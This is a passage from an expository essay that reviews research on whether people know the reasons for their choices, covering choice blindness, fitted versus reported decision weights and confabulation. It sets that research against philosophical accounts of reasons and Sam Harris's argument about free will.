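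The researchers then estimated from the choices how much weight each person had actually given to each attribute. In a simplified example, Anna chooses between two homes that differ only in size and kitchen. Sizes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, so on a scale from 0 to 1, the 2,000-square-foot home scores 0.5 and the 1,600-square-foot home scores 0.3. The larger home has a poor kitchen, which scores 0.2, and the smaller one has a good kitchen, which scores 0.8. In the standard model, Anna multiplies each score by the weight she gives that attribute, adds the results and chooses the home with the higher total.

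The larger home scores 0.2 higher on size and 0.6 lower on the kitchen. If Anna takes it, then under the model she must give size more than three times the weight of the kitchen. For example, weights of 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen would give the larger home a total of 0.415 and the smaller one 0.385. With equal weights, she would have taken the smaller home.

A single choice proves little, because Anna might have clicked carelessly. But after a hundred choices, a computer can find the weights that fit the whole set best. Suppose that for four attributes Anna's fitted weights, and the weights she reports, are these:

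| Attribute | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Quiet street | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Kitchen | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Décor | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Anna overstates three of the weights, and she wrongly thinks the kitchen mattered more than a quiet street. Her reports still correlate 0.90 with the fitted weights, because she is right that size mattered by far the most and décor the least. Her reports differ from the fitted weights by an average of 0.15. If she had swapped her answers for size and kitchen, the correlation would have been slightly below zero.

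The real participants did about as well as Anna when they chose homes, and less well when they chose films. Morris and colleagues report these results:

| | Homes (same choices for everyone) | Homes (different choices for each person) | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Mean correlation without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
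| Average gap between reported and fitted weights | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| People who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Leaving out the people who chose by a single attribute lowers the average correlations only a little, so they don't account for most of the good results. About half of the people choosing homes and 15% of those choosing films chose this way, and they could get a perfect correlation just by naming the attribute they used.

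People were less accurate about their method, meaning how they had turned the weights into a choice. Between a third and a half described their whole method correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. Only 40% had used the standard model from Anna's example. The rest had taken shortcuts, such as treating every attribute they cared about as equally important, or considering which home was better on an attribute but not by how much. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used the standard model, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

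Individuals' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured clearly predicted accuracy, and people who considered themselves insightful about their own minds did no better than others.

The 421 observers provided a stronger version of the outsider test. Each saw all the choices one participant had made and earned a bonus for accurately describing how that person had chosen. The participants had no such bonus, but the observers still did worse, with mean correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, against the participants' 0.80 and 0.57. The researchers scored each report against one person's own choices, so averaging couldn't hide participants' private knowledge as it could in the job-applicant experiment.

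These results would have surprised most specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict its outcome. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the experts predicted almost exactly how many people would describe their method correctly.

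The researchers themselves stress that accuracy doesn't have to come from introspection. The observers were partly accurate just from looking at the choices, and participants could have used the choices in the same way. Participants may also have known things about themselves that the observers didn't, for example that they had always hated small homes. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this kind of advantage, though they thought it was rare. Two findings here are indirect evidence against it. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in characteristics such as age. Morris and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by using a subtle visual cue to change how someone chooses, in a way she couldn't have predicted, and then seeing whether she can report the change.

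### Knowing one's reasons and missing an influence

The results of the stockings experiment and the home study are compatible because the two studies tested people's knowledge of different kinds of influence. In the home study, all nine listed attributes were obvious reasons for choosing a home, and people had the list in front of them both when they chose and when they reported. In the stockings experiment, the influence was a stocking's position on the table, which is no reason to think it better made. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially bad at noticing influences of this sort, including the order in which they see things and comparisons with whatever they saw just before.

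The same person could produce both kinds of result in one sitting. Suppose Anna cares about size but also has a slight tendency to pick whichever home is on the right. The researchers shuffled which home appeared on which side, so this tendency would make her choices a little less regular without favouring large homes or quiet streets. Her fitted weights and her score for self-knowledge would stay roughly the same. She would be largely right about what she had weighed but unaware that the side of the screen had affected her choices.

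So Harris's claim that people invent their reasons is too broad. The experiments give him good grounds for doubting people who say that nothing besides their stated reasons influenced them, but much weaker grounds for doubting a listener who says she passed over *Chinatown* because it bores her, since people seem to report considerations like boredom fairly well. She might be right even if a poster she has forgotten also nudged her towards *Alien*.

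These results may apply less well to a listener who compares two film titles in her head. Film choices produced the weakest correlations in the study, even though participants had a table of ratings to look at. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of what influences them when the attributes are less explicit.

Accurate reports like these also partly answer the unexplained-force claim. If someone asks Anna why she chose the larger home despite its poor kitchen, she can say that she cared far more about size, and the fitted weights will support her answer. Harris could then ask why she cared so much more about size. The researchers didn't ask anyone that question, and the fitted weights don't contain the answer.

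## Do people defend choices they never made?

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. If someone says why she chose a face that she had turned down, something is wrong with her explanation, and the researchers can tell this without knowing her real reasons.

### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, gave 120 people a series of choices between two photographs of women's faces. On some of them, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to swap the faces:

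1. The experimenter holds up two photographs, and the participant points to the face she finds more attractive.
2. He lays the photographs face down. Behind them he has hidden a second card, which shows the face she rejected.
3. He slides the hidden card across the table to her and covers the photograph she chose with his sleeve.
4. She picks up the card, and he asks her why she chose that face.

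Each participant saw 15 pairs of faces and explained six choices. For three of those six, the experimenter had swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants knew they would sometimes have to give reasons, but not about the swaps. The chosen face was out of sight for about two seconds.

After the researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, 354 swaps remained. People reported only 46 (13%) at the time. Even when they had unlimited time to look and the two faces bore little resemblance to each other, they reported no more than 27%.

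Interviewers then asked increasingly pointed questions. They described the experiment as a hypothetical one to people who had mentioned nothing odd, and asked whether they would notice such a swap. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would. Finally, the interviewers revealed the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped faces. Counting these later detections, people noticed at most 26% of the swaps. The researchers called this failure *choice blindness*, after change blindness, in which people miss a large change in a scene when something briefly interrupts their view.

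The effect extends beyond photographs. A reply to critics published with *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes a supermarket tasting stall where the researchers secretly switched jams and teas. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. They missed more than half even when a spicy cinnamon-apple jam was replaced with bitter grapefruit.

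### How the reasons compared

People explained the swapped faces about as readily as the ones they had chosen. In the 2005 experiment, raters who didn't know which answers were about swapped faces found both kinds equally emotional, detailed and confident. The answers were also about the same length, and people were no more likely to laugh or to have nothing to say when the face had been swapped. They questioned their own motives more often when explaining a swapped face, but only in 5% of those answers.

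For their 2006 article, Johansson and colleagues recorded another 80 people and compared 228 answers about real choices with 163 about swapped ones. They used more than 30 measures, including pauses, words such as "perhaps", and patterns that other researchers had found in lies. They found two small differences. In longer answers, people used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. With so many comparisons, differences of this size could easily be chance. Using the same methods, the researchers found more than twenty differences between men's and women's answers, so the methods could detect differences.

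Some people described the face they had originally preferred, such as those who said they had chosen a woman for her smile while holding a picture of a solemn one. But others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. The researchers give the example of someone who says he loves blondes after choosing the dark-haired woman.

Two explanations can sound alike even though one speaker remembers something and the other is making it up. So if nobody can tell explanations of real choices from explanations of swapped ones, it doesn't follow that people invent both. Lies and true statements are also hard to tell apart, though only the lies are made up. According to work that Johansson and colleagues cite, untrained people can barely distinguish them, and software that analyses the words gets only 60–65% right.

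### Altered political opinions

Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) asked about matters more important to people, the issues that divided Argentine voters just before the 2015 presidential run-off.

In the smaller of their two experiments, magicians stopped 56 people in Buenos Aires and asked how far they agreed with 12 political statements. While each person marked her answers on a line running from "absolutely disagree" to "absolutely agree", the magician filled in a second questionnaire with some of the answers reversed. He then switched the two and asked her to justify some of "her" answers. People noticed something wrong with 40% of the 131 reversed answers they had to justify. Those who noticed blamed themselves for a slip, and none of them suspected a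 trick. Although the reversed answers made each person look like a supporter of the other side, nobody who had named a candidate changed their vote. (In an earlier Swedish version, some people did change their voting intentions.)

The online experiment was much larger, and 3,106 people completed it. For 2,472 of them, the program later displayed four of their answers and secretly moved two to the other side of the midpoint. Participants said how confident they were in each answer and whether they wanted to change it. They left 55% of the 4,848 altered answers unchanged. They also asked to change about 7% of the unaltered answers, so not every correction means that someone noticed the alteration.

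People corrected only about a quarter of the alterations to views they held weakly, but far more of those to views they held strongly. Voters were also harder to fool on the subjects their side cared about most, which were welfare and the distribution of wealth for government supporters and corruption for opposition voters.

The 55% figure needs careful interpretation because the program always moved an answer to just past the midpoint, at 40 or 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who had marked 55 might have seen 40 and reasonably thought it was close enough. Participants in the online version were also never asked for a reason, so it measured only how often people let an altered opinion stand. The evidence of how they defended one comes only from the street experiment, which had 56 participants.

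People were also less confident in the altered answers they didn't correct, averaging 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers about equally close to the midpoint. Rieznik and colleagues think this shows that people detected the alterations unconsciously. Some people may instead have partly or fully noticed the alterations and chosen not to correct them.

### Comparing brain signals with false feedback

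In these experiments, a person's memory of her choice competes with what is in front of her. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure the two influences separately. Thirty people looked at overlapping, half-transparent images of a face and a spiral, and chose which to concentrate on for about five seconds. Each picture faded in and out of visual noise nearly twice a second, the face growing clearer as the spiral grew fainter. Scalp electrodes recorded the brain's response to this rhythm, and a computer worked out which picture the response followed more closely.

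The computer then displayed one of the pictures as feedback on which one the person had been concentrating on. In a quarter of the 480 trials, it was programmed to display the opposite of what it had detected. After all of these false trials and a third of the others, people reported which picture they had really chosen and how confident they were.

Their reports agreed with the computer's reading 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% of the time after false feedback. Sixteen of the participants also did a block of trials without feedback, and their accuracy fell between the two. People were more accurate when the brain signal clearly favoured one picture. When it was weak and variable, they were more likely to accept false feedback, and they did so with more confidence. After false feedback, 46% of their confident reports agreed with the computer, compared with 66% of their unconfident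 ones.

The researchers conclude that people combine internal evidence about what they chose with external cues, and follow the cues when the internal evidence is poor. This fits the political experiment, in which people most often accepted alterations to weak opinions. External cues can also mislead people into rejecting an outcome they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people did this confidently when they had reached the outcome through an incorrect action.

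However, the computer also made mistakes. When the researchers tested it on trials where they had told people which picture to concentrate on, it identified the picture correctly about 78% of the time. If it did about as well in the main experiment, roughly a fifth of the "false" feedback was actually true. In that case, the 43% of reports that disagreed with the computer after false feedback can't all be errors, and some of the most confident ones may have been correct. The 14-point gap between true and false feedback is better evidence, because the researchers decided at random when to give false feedback.

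Rebouillat and colleagues also warned participants that the feedback might deceive them. They call a wrong report a confabulation, but a participant could misreport what they chose without offering any explanation for it. The experiment helps explain how a swap can succeed, but because it never asked participants for reasons, it doesn't test what people say when asked why they made a choice.

### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

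All these detection rates depend on people saying that something is wrong. In a commentary published with the 2006 article, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that some participants might suspect a swap but not want to tell the experimenter. The Lund group replied that they had by then tested nearly 500 people, many of whom were utterly surprised to learn of the swaps. They also thought it would be odd for people to notice a swap, hide it, and then insist that they would have noticed one.

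Still, several later experiments found that people mentioned many more swaps afterwards than at the time. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) ran a computer version with 32 people, who reported 17% of the swaps straight away. By the time the researchers had asked a general question about problems with the task, three quarters of them had mentioned a swap. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), adolescents reported about 10% of swaps at once and more than half afterwards.

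Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two experiments to test whether people noticed swaps without reporting them. In one, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs and picked the one they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. In the other, 23 people chose the more attractive of two women's faces, shown in black and white. Everyone made 30 choices, and the computer swapped eight of them. It showed the picture for five seconds before anyone had to explain their choice, so that people had time to notice a swap. A camera measured their pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised.

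After the last trial, the researchers asked whether people had noticed anything special. Then they revealed the swaps, showed people all the pairs again and asked which ones the computer had swapped. The results were:

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Swaps people reported at once | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Unreported swaps people identified later | 83.3% | 29.4% |
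| Reported swaps people identified later | 86.5% | 52.7% |
| Unswapped pairs people wrongly picked out | 3.3% | 8.7% |

With the colour photographs, people later identified most of the swaps they had not reported, at almost the same rate as those they had reported. Only 10 of the 41 people reported the first swap when it happened, but 31 later identified it. In all, 33 of the 41 seem to have noticed at least one swap without reporting it.

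Many participants explained this by saying they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a fault. Ten people reported none of the eight swaps, yet they later identified between six and seven of them on average. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant was audibly surprised by the first two swaps but still gave reasons for choosing the pictures.

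### How strong is this evidence?

The memory test has an obvious weakness because people took it after learning about the swaps. Someone might remember praising a dull photograph, see it again beside a much better one, and work out that she would not have chosen it. She would then identify the swap correctly without having noticed it at the time. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that memory and hindsight may have affected these answers.

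But 30 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment mentioned the changed pictures when asked only whether they had noticed anything special. Some of these 30 people had reported no swaps during the task. Hindsight can't explain their answers, because the researchers hadn't yet told them about the trick.

The results for the faces are harder to interpret because people remembered the faces so badly. They later identified only about half of the swaps they had reported, so the test must also have missed many swaps that they noticed silently. A rough calculation that corrects for this and for lucky guesses suggests that people noticed just under half of the unreported face swaps and nearly all of the unreported swaps with the colour photographs. It assumes that they were as likely to remember a swap they noticed silently as one they reported.

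People's pupils widened more at swaps than at unswapped pictures, whether or not they reported the swap. The researchers see this as further evidence of silent noticing. With the colour photographs, pupils did not clearly widen at swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. Only 16 usable trials fell into this group, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. With the faces, pupils widened even at these swaps. People might have noticed them and forgotten, but pupils can also respond to things people aren't aware of. In an earlier eye-tracking study, members of the Lund group also found wider pupils at unreported swaps, and attributed them to mental effort without awareness.

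These figures are all uncertain because the two experiments had only 64 participants. Each person also faced eight swaps, compared with three in the original study, and people reported more of them as the task went on, presumably because they came to expect them. On a computer, it is also easy to blame a slip of the finger or a bug. Someone who has just pointed at a photograph and been handed one has little reason to suspect either, so she may be more likely to doubt her own memory. She might equally find it more awkward to accuse a person than a program. We therefore can't infer from the computer version how many of the original participants stayed silent.

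The original experiment did include a similar test, in which people who claimed to have noticed a swap could pick out the swapped faces, but this added few detections. However, it used black-and-white photographs of strangers, and people in the newer face experiment often failed to remember such photographs even when they had certainly noticed the swap. Detection also varies with the expressions on the faces, so there is probably no single rate at which people miss swaps. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and only 18% of swaps between sad ones.

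### Playing along with the experimenter

Of the ten people who reported none of the photograph swaps, eight said that they had given reasons for choosing the wrong picture. If they knew they were doing so, their reasons were post-hoc justifications but not confabulations, because they hadn't lost track of what they had chosen. They would be like an employee who has to present a colleague's proposal and finds something to say for it.

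(This evidence comes from asking people afterwards why they behaved as they did, which is the kind of report in dispute. In this case there is some independent support for it, because the same people could say which pictures the computer had swapped.)

Others may have changed their minds. A participant who hardly cares which of two sunset pictures she picks may be shown the one she didn't choose, find that she likes it just as well, and say what she likes about it. Several people in the photograph experiment remarked that the two pictures were very similar, and one called the choice "a 50:50 decision". Such a participant may be right about why she likes the picture now, but this can't have been why she chose the other one a moment earlier.

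One experiment suggests that secretly changing a person's rating seldom erases the original judgement. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how likeable 20 faces were, then secretly moved three of each person's ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. People reported 40.5% of these changes while explaining their ratings. When the researchers later told them that some ratings were false and asked for the original ones, they gave the altered rating only about 3% of the time. They recalled the exact original in 43% of the cases they had missed and 52% of those they had reported, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people may have rated the faces afresh instead of remembering, but even so, most had not adopted the false rating.

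Silent noticing and changes of mind probably don't explain every case. In the newer face experiment, people neither reported nor later identified 26% of the swaps, and some participants in the original study could hardly believe it when they learnt of the swaps. The man who says he loves blondes would be confabulating if he had no idea that he had chosen a brunette. Some people probably do sincerely defend choices they never made, but these experiments can't show how often, because none of them reliably separates people who were fooled from people who were going along with it.

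### Reasons for real choices

Choice blindness is evidence that people can produce reasons on demand for a choice they did not make, and that these reasons sound just like the ones they give for real choices. This is true whether or not they know they are doing it. If they do know, their fluency is perhaps even more striking, since they can argue for one picture while remembering that they preferred the other.

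These experiments don't show that the reasons people give for real choices are false. Suppose nobody in them remembers why she chose a face, and everyone simply looks at the card in her hand and names something attractive about it. Without a swap, a participant is looking at the same face she chose a few seconds earlier, and her tastes haven't changed. If she says she liked the smile, the smile probably did attract her. This method fails when the face is swapped, but that is no reason to think it usually fails.

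The Lund group is more cautious about this than many people who cite them. When Moore and Haggard took choice blindness to suggest that our introspections are confabulatory, the group replied that introspections about some forms of decision "may (sometimes) be" confabulatory. They consider it an open question whether reports on real choices contain much confabulation. The study of imaginary homes and real films, in which people's reports were often fairly accurate, gives more direct evidence on that question.

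Harris's listener is also explaining a choice she really made. Nobody swapped her film, so these experiments give little reason to doubt that she passed over *Chinatown* because it bores her.

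## Is a hidden influence the real reason for a choice?

Shoppers in the stockings experiment talked about the quality of the pair they had picked and never mentioned its position on the table. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, gives the usual interpretation that the shoppers had no introspective access to their real reasons and so confabulated others. The philosopher Constantine Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, thinks this is confused, because position was probably nobody's reason for choosing a pair. Position may explain why a shopper thought one pair was better, but she chose that pair because she thought it was better.

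Sandis calls the consideration a person acts on their *agential reason*. The shopper's is that this pair is finer, which may be false. A *nesting reason* is a fact that explains why she took something to be a reason, and she may know nothing about it. For example, the smell from a bakery makes a passer-by hungry, and he buys a loaf. The smell helps to explain why he wanted bread, but he didn't count it in the loaf's favour.

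Sandis's main claim is that a nesting reason doesn't compete with an agential reason. Finding out about the smell doesn't show that the man was wrong about why he bought the loaf.

### Professor Moody's marks

Sandis's main example is Professor Moody, who believes he marks essays purely on merit, but whose marks in fact depend on his moods. In one mood he finds a student's reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, and in another he might have found it imaginative. A mood can affect what he believes about an essay, whether he treats that belief as grounds for a lower mark, and how much weight he gives it.

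If the student asks about her mark, Moody might say that the essay lacks structure and the Iglesias reference is pedestrian. Sandis thinks this would be a correct report of Moody's reasons. Moody doesn't think "I'm in a bad mood, so I'll take off five marks". He wrongly believes that his standards are steady, but he isn't wrong about the faults that led him to lower the mark.

The student could still complain that the marking was unfair, even if Moody reported his reasons accurately. If her friend made the same joke and got a better mark on a sunnier day, Moody's mood explains the difference. But the joke is still what he objected to in her essay.

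Ordinary English makes it easy to confuse the reason for a choice with the person's reason for making it. Sandis points out that BSE can be the reason for a cow's death without being the cow's reason for dying. Similarly, the colour of a packet can be the reason for a customer's choice without being her reason for choosing that packet. He complains that Nisbett and Wilson switch between "reasons" and "influences" as if they meant the same thing, so it is unclear which the shoppers thought they had to report.

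However, nearly all the shoppers also denied that position had influenced them. Sandis would like to know exactly how the question was worded, but on any natural reading, their denial was wrong if position affected what they thought of the stockings. His distinction supports what they said about their reasons, but not this denial.

Newell and Shanks make a similar point about immediate and distant causes. A diner orders spinach because she thinks it is healthy, and she thinks so because her mother once told her it was full of iron. Even if she has forgotten the conversation, it would be wrong to say that something unconscious made the decision. The shopper's belief is less well supported than the diner's, because a mother's advice is some evidence about spinach, while a place on a table is no evidence about stockings. But the shopper could still have acted on her belief.

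### Having a reason and acting on it

Sandis is right about the stockings only if the shopper thought her pair was finer and chose it because she thought so. For Davidson, this means the thought must have helped to cause her choice. In his 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he takes a reason to be an attitude in favour of a certain kind of action, together with a belief that the particular action is of that kind.

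Many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons couldn't be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, gives Davidson most of the credit for changing this.

Sandis doesn't think agential reasons are states of mind, and a supposed fact can't cause anything if it's false. But we can still apply Davidson's test by asking whether *believing* that the pair was finer caused the shopper to choose it.

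She may have chosen the last pair because it felt softer than the others when she reached it. But she might instead have chosen it out of habit and noticed its softness only when the interviewer asked her why. She would give the same answer in both cases, but in the second it would be a confabulation if she sincerely offered it as the cause of her choice.

Sandis proposes a way to tell these apart. A stated reason plays no part in a choice if the hidden influence would have produced the same choice whatever the person took her reason to be. He believes the evidence confirms that packaging and position influence choices by changing what people believe about the goods. One of his examples is a study that the journalist Vance Packard described in 1957. Researchers gave housewives the same detergent in three boxes of different colours to try for a few weeks. The women said the detergent in the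 yellow box was too strong, and some said it had ruined their clothes. They complained that the detergent in the blue box left clothes looking dirty, and they praised the third.

This supports Sandis fairly well, since the women had presumably formed these opinions while doing the washing. The stockings experiment gives him less support because nobody recorded what the shoppers thought of each pair before they chose. Researchers could repeat it and have people rate each pair as they handled it, before choosing. Higher ratings for the later pairs would make Sandis's interpretation more likely.

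He also says there is no evidence that people are systematically deceived about their agential reasons. Even if that's true, it doesn't show that people are usually right about them. The study of imaginary homes is better evidence that they are, because people's reports generally matched their choices.

Davidson accepts that people can be wrong about their own reasons, especially when one of two reasons is more flattering. In his example, someone poisons Charles and believes she did it to spare him pain. She did want to spare him pain, but she also wanted him out of the way. She may be mistaken about which motive made her do it. Davidson adds that what people later call the reason for an action was often one consideration among many at the time. Anna may have been moved by the film's lightness along with its length and its cast. Her answer to her colleague, "I wanted something light", would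 then be true but make the decision sound simpler than it was.

### Explanations that fail the test

The split-brain patient P.S. confabulated when he cited the chicken shed to explain why he had pointed to the shovel. He seems to have thought of the shed only after pointing, too late for the thought to have caused the movement.

Sandis treats such behaviour as not done for a reason. That seems hasty in this case. The right half of P.S.'s brain had seen the snow, which the shovel matched well, and could answer some questions by itself. If it selected the shovel because shovels go with snow, the hidden influence looks a lot like a real reason, though one P.S. couldn't put into words. So an influence can be hidden and still be someone's reason. A stocking's position isn't a reason for choosing it because hardly anybody thinks that being on the right makes a stocking better.

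The man who was handed a photograph of a blonde and said he loved blondes also fails the test if he meant to explain his earlier choice, because he had chosen the dark-haired woman. Sandis suggests that such people may have had no reason for their original choice. They assume they must have had one and supply one, perhaps because this makes them feel better. Others may have had a reason and forgotten it.

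Sandis's distinction helps less with the students who said "Tide" after learning the words "ocean" and "moon". If the name simply came to mind, they didn't weigh up anything in its favour, so they had no agential reason to report. A student who explains her answer by saying that her mother uses Tide is guessing at what brought the name to mind, and may well be wrong.

Another of Sandis's examples is harder to classify. Frank hires Arno over Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank believes otherwise only because of a gender bias he doesn't know he has. Sandis says Frank's reason was Arno's supposed speed, not the bias. He thinks the distinction matters morally and legally, since the law may treat a biased decision differently from one made for reasons to do with sex or race.

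But suppose Frank had seen the results of a typing test in which Maureen came first. His bias might then have made Arno seem more punctual, or better with clients. If Frank would always have found some reason to hire Arno, his belief about typing made no difference to who got the job, so it seems to fail Sandis's test. It may still pass Davidson's, because something can be a cause even if something else would have had the same effect in its absence. A woman who takes the bus to work gets there by bus, even if she would have taken a taxi had the bus not come. So Frank might correctly report the belief that led him to hire Arno and still give Maureen a very poor explanation of why she was never going to get the job.

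### Why did that reason count?

The unexplained-force claim grants that a stated reason moved the agent, and asks why it did. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whom Sandis quotes, says that once we know someone's reasons, we can always ask how she came to be "the sort of person to be influenced by such features". Sandis's nesting reasons are answers to that question. Harris's listener might explain her choice like this:

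1. She chose *Alien* because *Chinatown* bores her.
2. Her boredom counted against *Chinatown* because she wanted an exciting evening.
3. She wanted excitement because she had spent the day in meetings.
4. Meetings make her restless, though they make her sister sleepy, because she has a restless temperament.
5. She has that temperament because of her genes and upbringing.

She may have had the first two in mind while choosing, but she probably didn't think about the meetings and almost certainly didn't think about her genes. By the end of the list, she knows no more about herself than her sister does, and she can't explain why those genes produce restlessness.

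Every explanation leaves something unexplained in this way. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of the moon, which always shows the earth the same side because it turns once on its axis in the time it takes to orbit the earth. This is a good explanation even for someone who has no idea why the two times match. Lipton calls the series of further questions the "why regress" and considers it harmless, because an answer can explain something without having been explained itself. If the listener can't explain her choice until she reaches the end of her list, then astronomers can't explain why we see only one side of the moon. That limit would apply to every explanation, so it would give no special reason to doubt that her choice was her own.

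Harris may only want one more step of explanation when he asks why finding *Chinatown* boring did not have the opposite effect. This question often has an answer. Davidson notes that when people explain what they did, they usually mention either a belief or a desire, because the other is obvious. Someone who says she turned down a film because it was boring doesn't need to add that she wanted not to be bored. Her belief and desire together explain why boredom counted against the film. Someone who wants to fall asleep might choose a film because it is boring.

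It is harder to explain why her boredom was strong enough to decide her choice. She may also have been tired, or have been meaning to see *Chinatown* for years. Davidson accepts that showing how one reason supports an action doesn't show how it weighs against competing reasons. But he adds that we can be sure of a cause without being able to predict when it would be enough. Someone who sees a rock hit a window knows why the window broke, even if they couldn't say which blows would break which windows. Similarly, the listener could know that boredom decided her choice without knowing how boring a film has to be before she rejects it. The unexplained-force claim is therefore fairly convincing about how strong a person's reasons are, but much less convincing about which option those reasons favor.

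Harris's own view of belief suggests that some reasons do explain what they produce. In *The Marionette's Lament*, he makes fun of the idea that people are voluntarily convinced by evidence and argument, comparing it to thinking that one has decided to obey the law of gravity. Suppose a student works through a proof that there is no largest prime number and comes to believe it. If someone asks why the proof led her to this conclusion and not the opposite one, she can show how it follows. One can still ask how she came to be a person who follows proofs, but she has explained why the proof supports what she now believes.

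The comparison with gravity is limited because a person falls whether or not she understands gravity, but an argument can't convince her in this way unless she follows it. In the discussion below the essay *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will*, its author objects to any account that can't distinguish being convinced by an argument from falling off a cliff. Good arguments also often fail to convince people. Harris complains in his reply to Dennett that seeing someone give up a cherished opinion is about as common as seeing a supernova. So we may need to know something about the listener to explain why an argument convinced her but not her brother.

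Choosing a film differs from following a proof because nothing about *Alien* or *Chinatown* makes it the only sensible choice. The listener therefore can't explain the outcome just by pointing to the films.

### "For no particular reason"

Sometimes people have nothing to say even to the first "why?". In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if we can ask "why?" about it, as a request for a reason for acting. But she accepted "for no particular reason" as an answer, just as "none" answers the question of how much money you have in your pocket. She held that even "I don't know why I did it" doesn't show that the question was out of place.

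Lilian O'Brien disputes the comparison with money in *Actions and questions*. If someone asks why you stole the tarts and you say you didn't, you are correcting the question's assumption that you did. O'Brien thinks "no reason" also corrects the question, because "why?" assumes there was a reason. Davidson takes "for no reason" to mean that there was no *further* reason beyond wanting to do the thing. O'Brien replies that a person idly drumming her fingers on a table may not particularly want to. But all three allow that someone who says "for no reason" may have acted intentionally.

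So a listener who says she picked *Alien* for no particular reason may be right. Her choice presumably had causes that she can't identify, but they needn't have been her reasons for making it.

If people gave this answer more often, they would probably confabulate less. Jefferson suggests that they don't because they want an explanation that makes their behaviour look sensible. "I felt like it" and "I was in a good mood" may be true, but they give at most a cause. Asking someone why she chose one of four identical pairs of stockings invites her to think that there must have been a good reason.

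Harris could accept all of this, since acting intentionally may not be enough for acting freely. A man with a compulsion to wash his hands, for example, washes them intentionally. Anscombe's more limited point is that having no reason to give for an action doesn't turn it into something that merely happened to the person.

### Not knowing and not controlling

Harris's best reply is that the listener didn't control or choose the causes of her decision, and that knowing them wouldn't change this. In his answer to Dennett, he asks the average person to consider the roots of his behaviour that he can't see or feel, can't control, and "did not summon into existence". Only the first of these is a matter of ignorance. Suppose a neuroscientist gave the listener a complete and correct explanation of why her boredom outweighed her tiredness, going back to her childhood. She could then account for her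 choice even in Harris's demanding sense, but she still wouldn't have controlled or chosen any of its causes. Similarly, the student can explain why the proof supports its conclusion, but she didn't choose to find it convincing.

Pereboom (2017), in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, sides with Harris on similar grounds. He agrees with Dennett that even if determinism were true, people would shape, control and cause their own actions in robust ways, but he denies that this is the kind of control in dispute. His argument doesn't require anyone to be wrong about their reasons or unable to explain them.

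This reply strengthens Harris's position, but it drops the requirement that people can account for their decisions, which is half of the authorship condition. If a complete explanation wouldn't make the listener any freer, then being unable to give one doesn't make her unfree. Her ignorance may still be a reminder that she didn't choose her own tastes, but hardly anyone thinks that people choose all of their tastes. The argument now depends on the principle that a choice isn't one's own unless one also controls where it came from, which is close to what Galen Strawson defends.

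Davidson addresses a related worry, that if actions have causes, the agent is a helpless victim of whatever happens in her. He suspects that it comes from assuming that every cause needs somebody to bring it about. On that assumption, if the listener caused her own choice, she must have done something to cause it, and something before that to cause *that*, without end. If she didn't cause it, it seems that something else did it to her. Davidson answers that "some causes have no agents". Her boredom with *Chinatown* is a state she is in, not a further action of hers or something another person is doing to her. Because this state is her reason for the choice as well as its cause, Davidson counts the choice as free and intentional.

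This removes the reason to see the listener as a victim, but it doesn't show that she could deserve praise or blame for her choice, which Pereboom denies. Harris says he never meant to portray people as victims. The cover of *Free Will* shows a puppet theatre, but he explains in his reply to Dennett that he wasn't suggesting a puppeteer who overrides people's actual beliefs and desires. He thinks people act on their own desires, which come from causes they did not choose.

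## Does conscious thought change what people decide?

When Harris calls people witnesses of their decisions, he could mean that conscious thinking has no effect on what they decide, or something weaker.

### What kind of witness?

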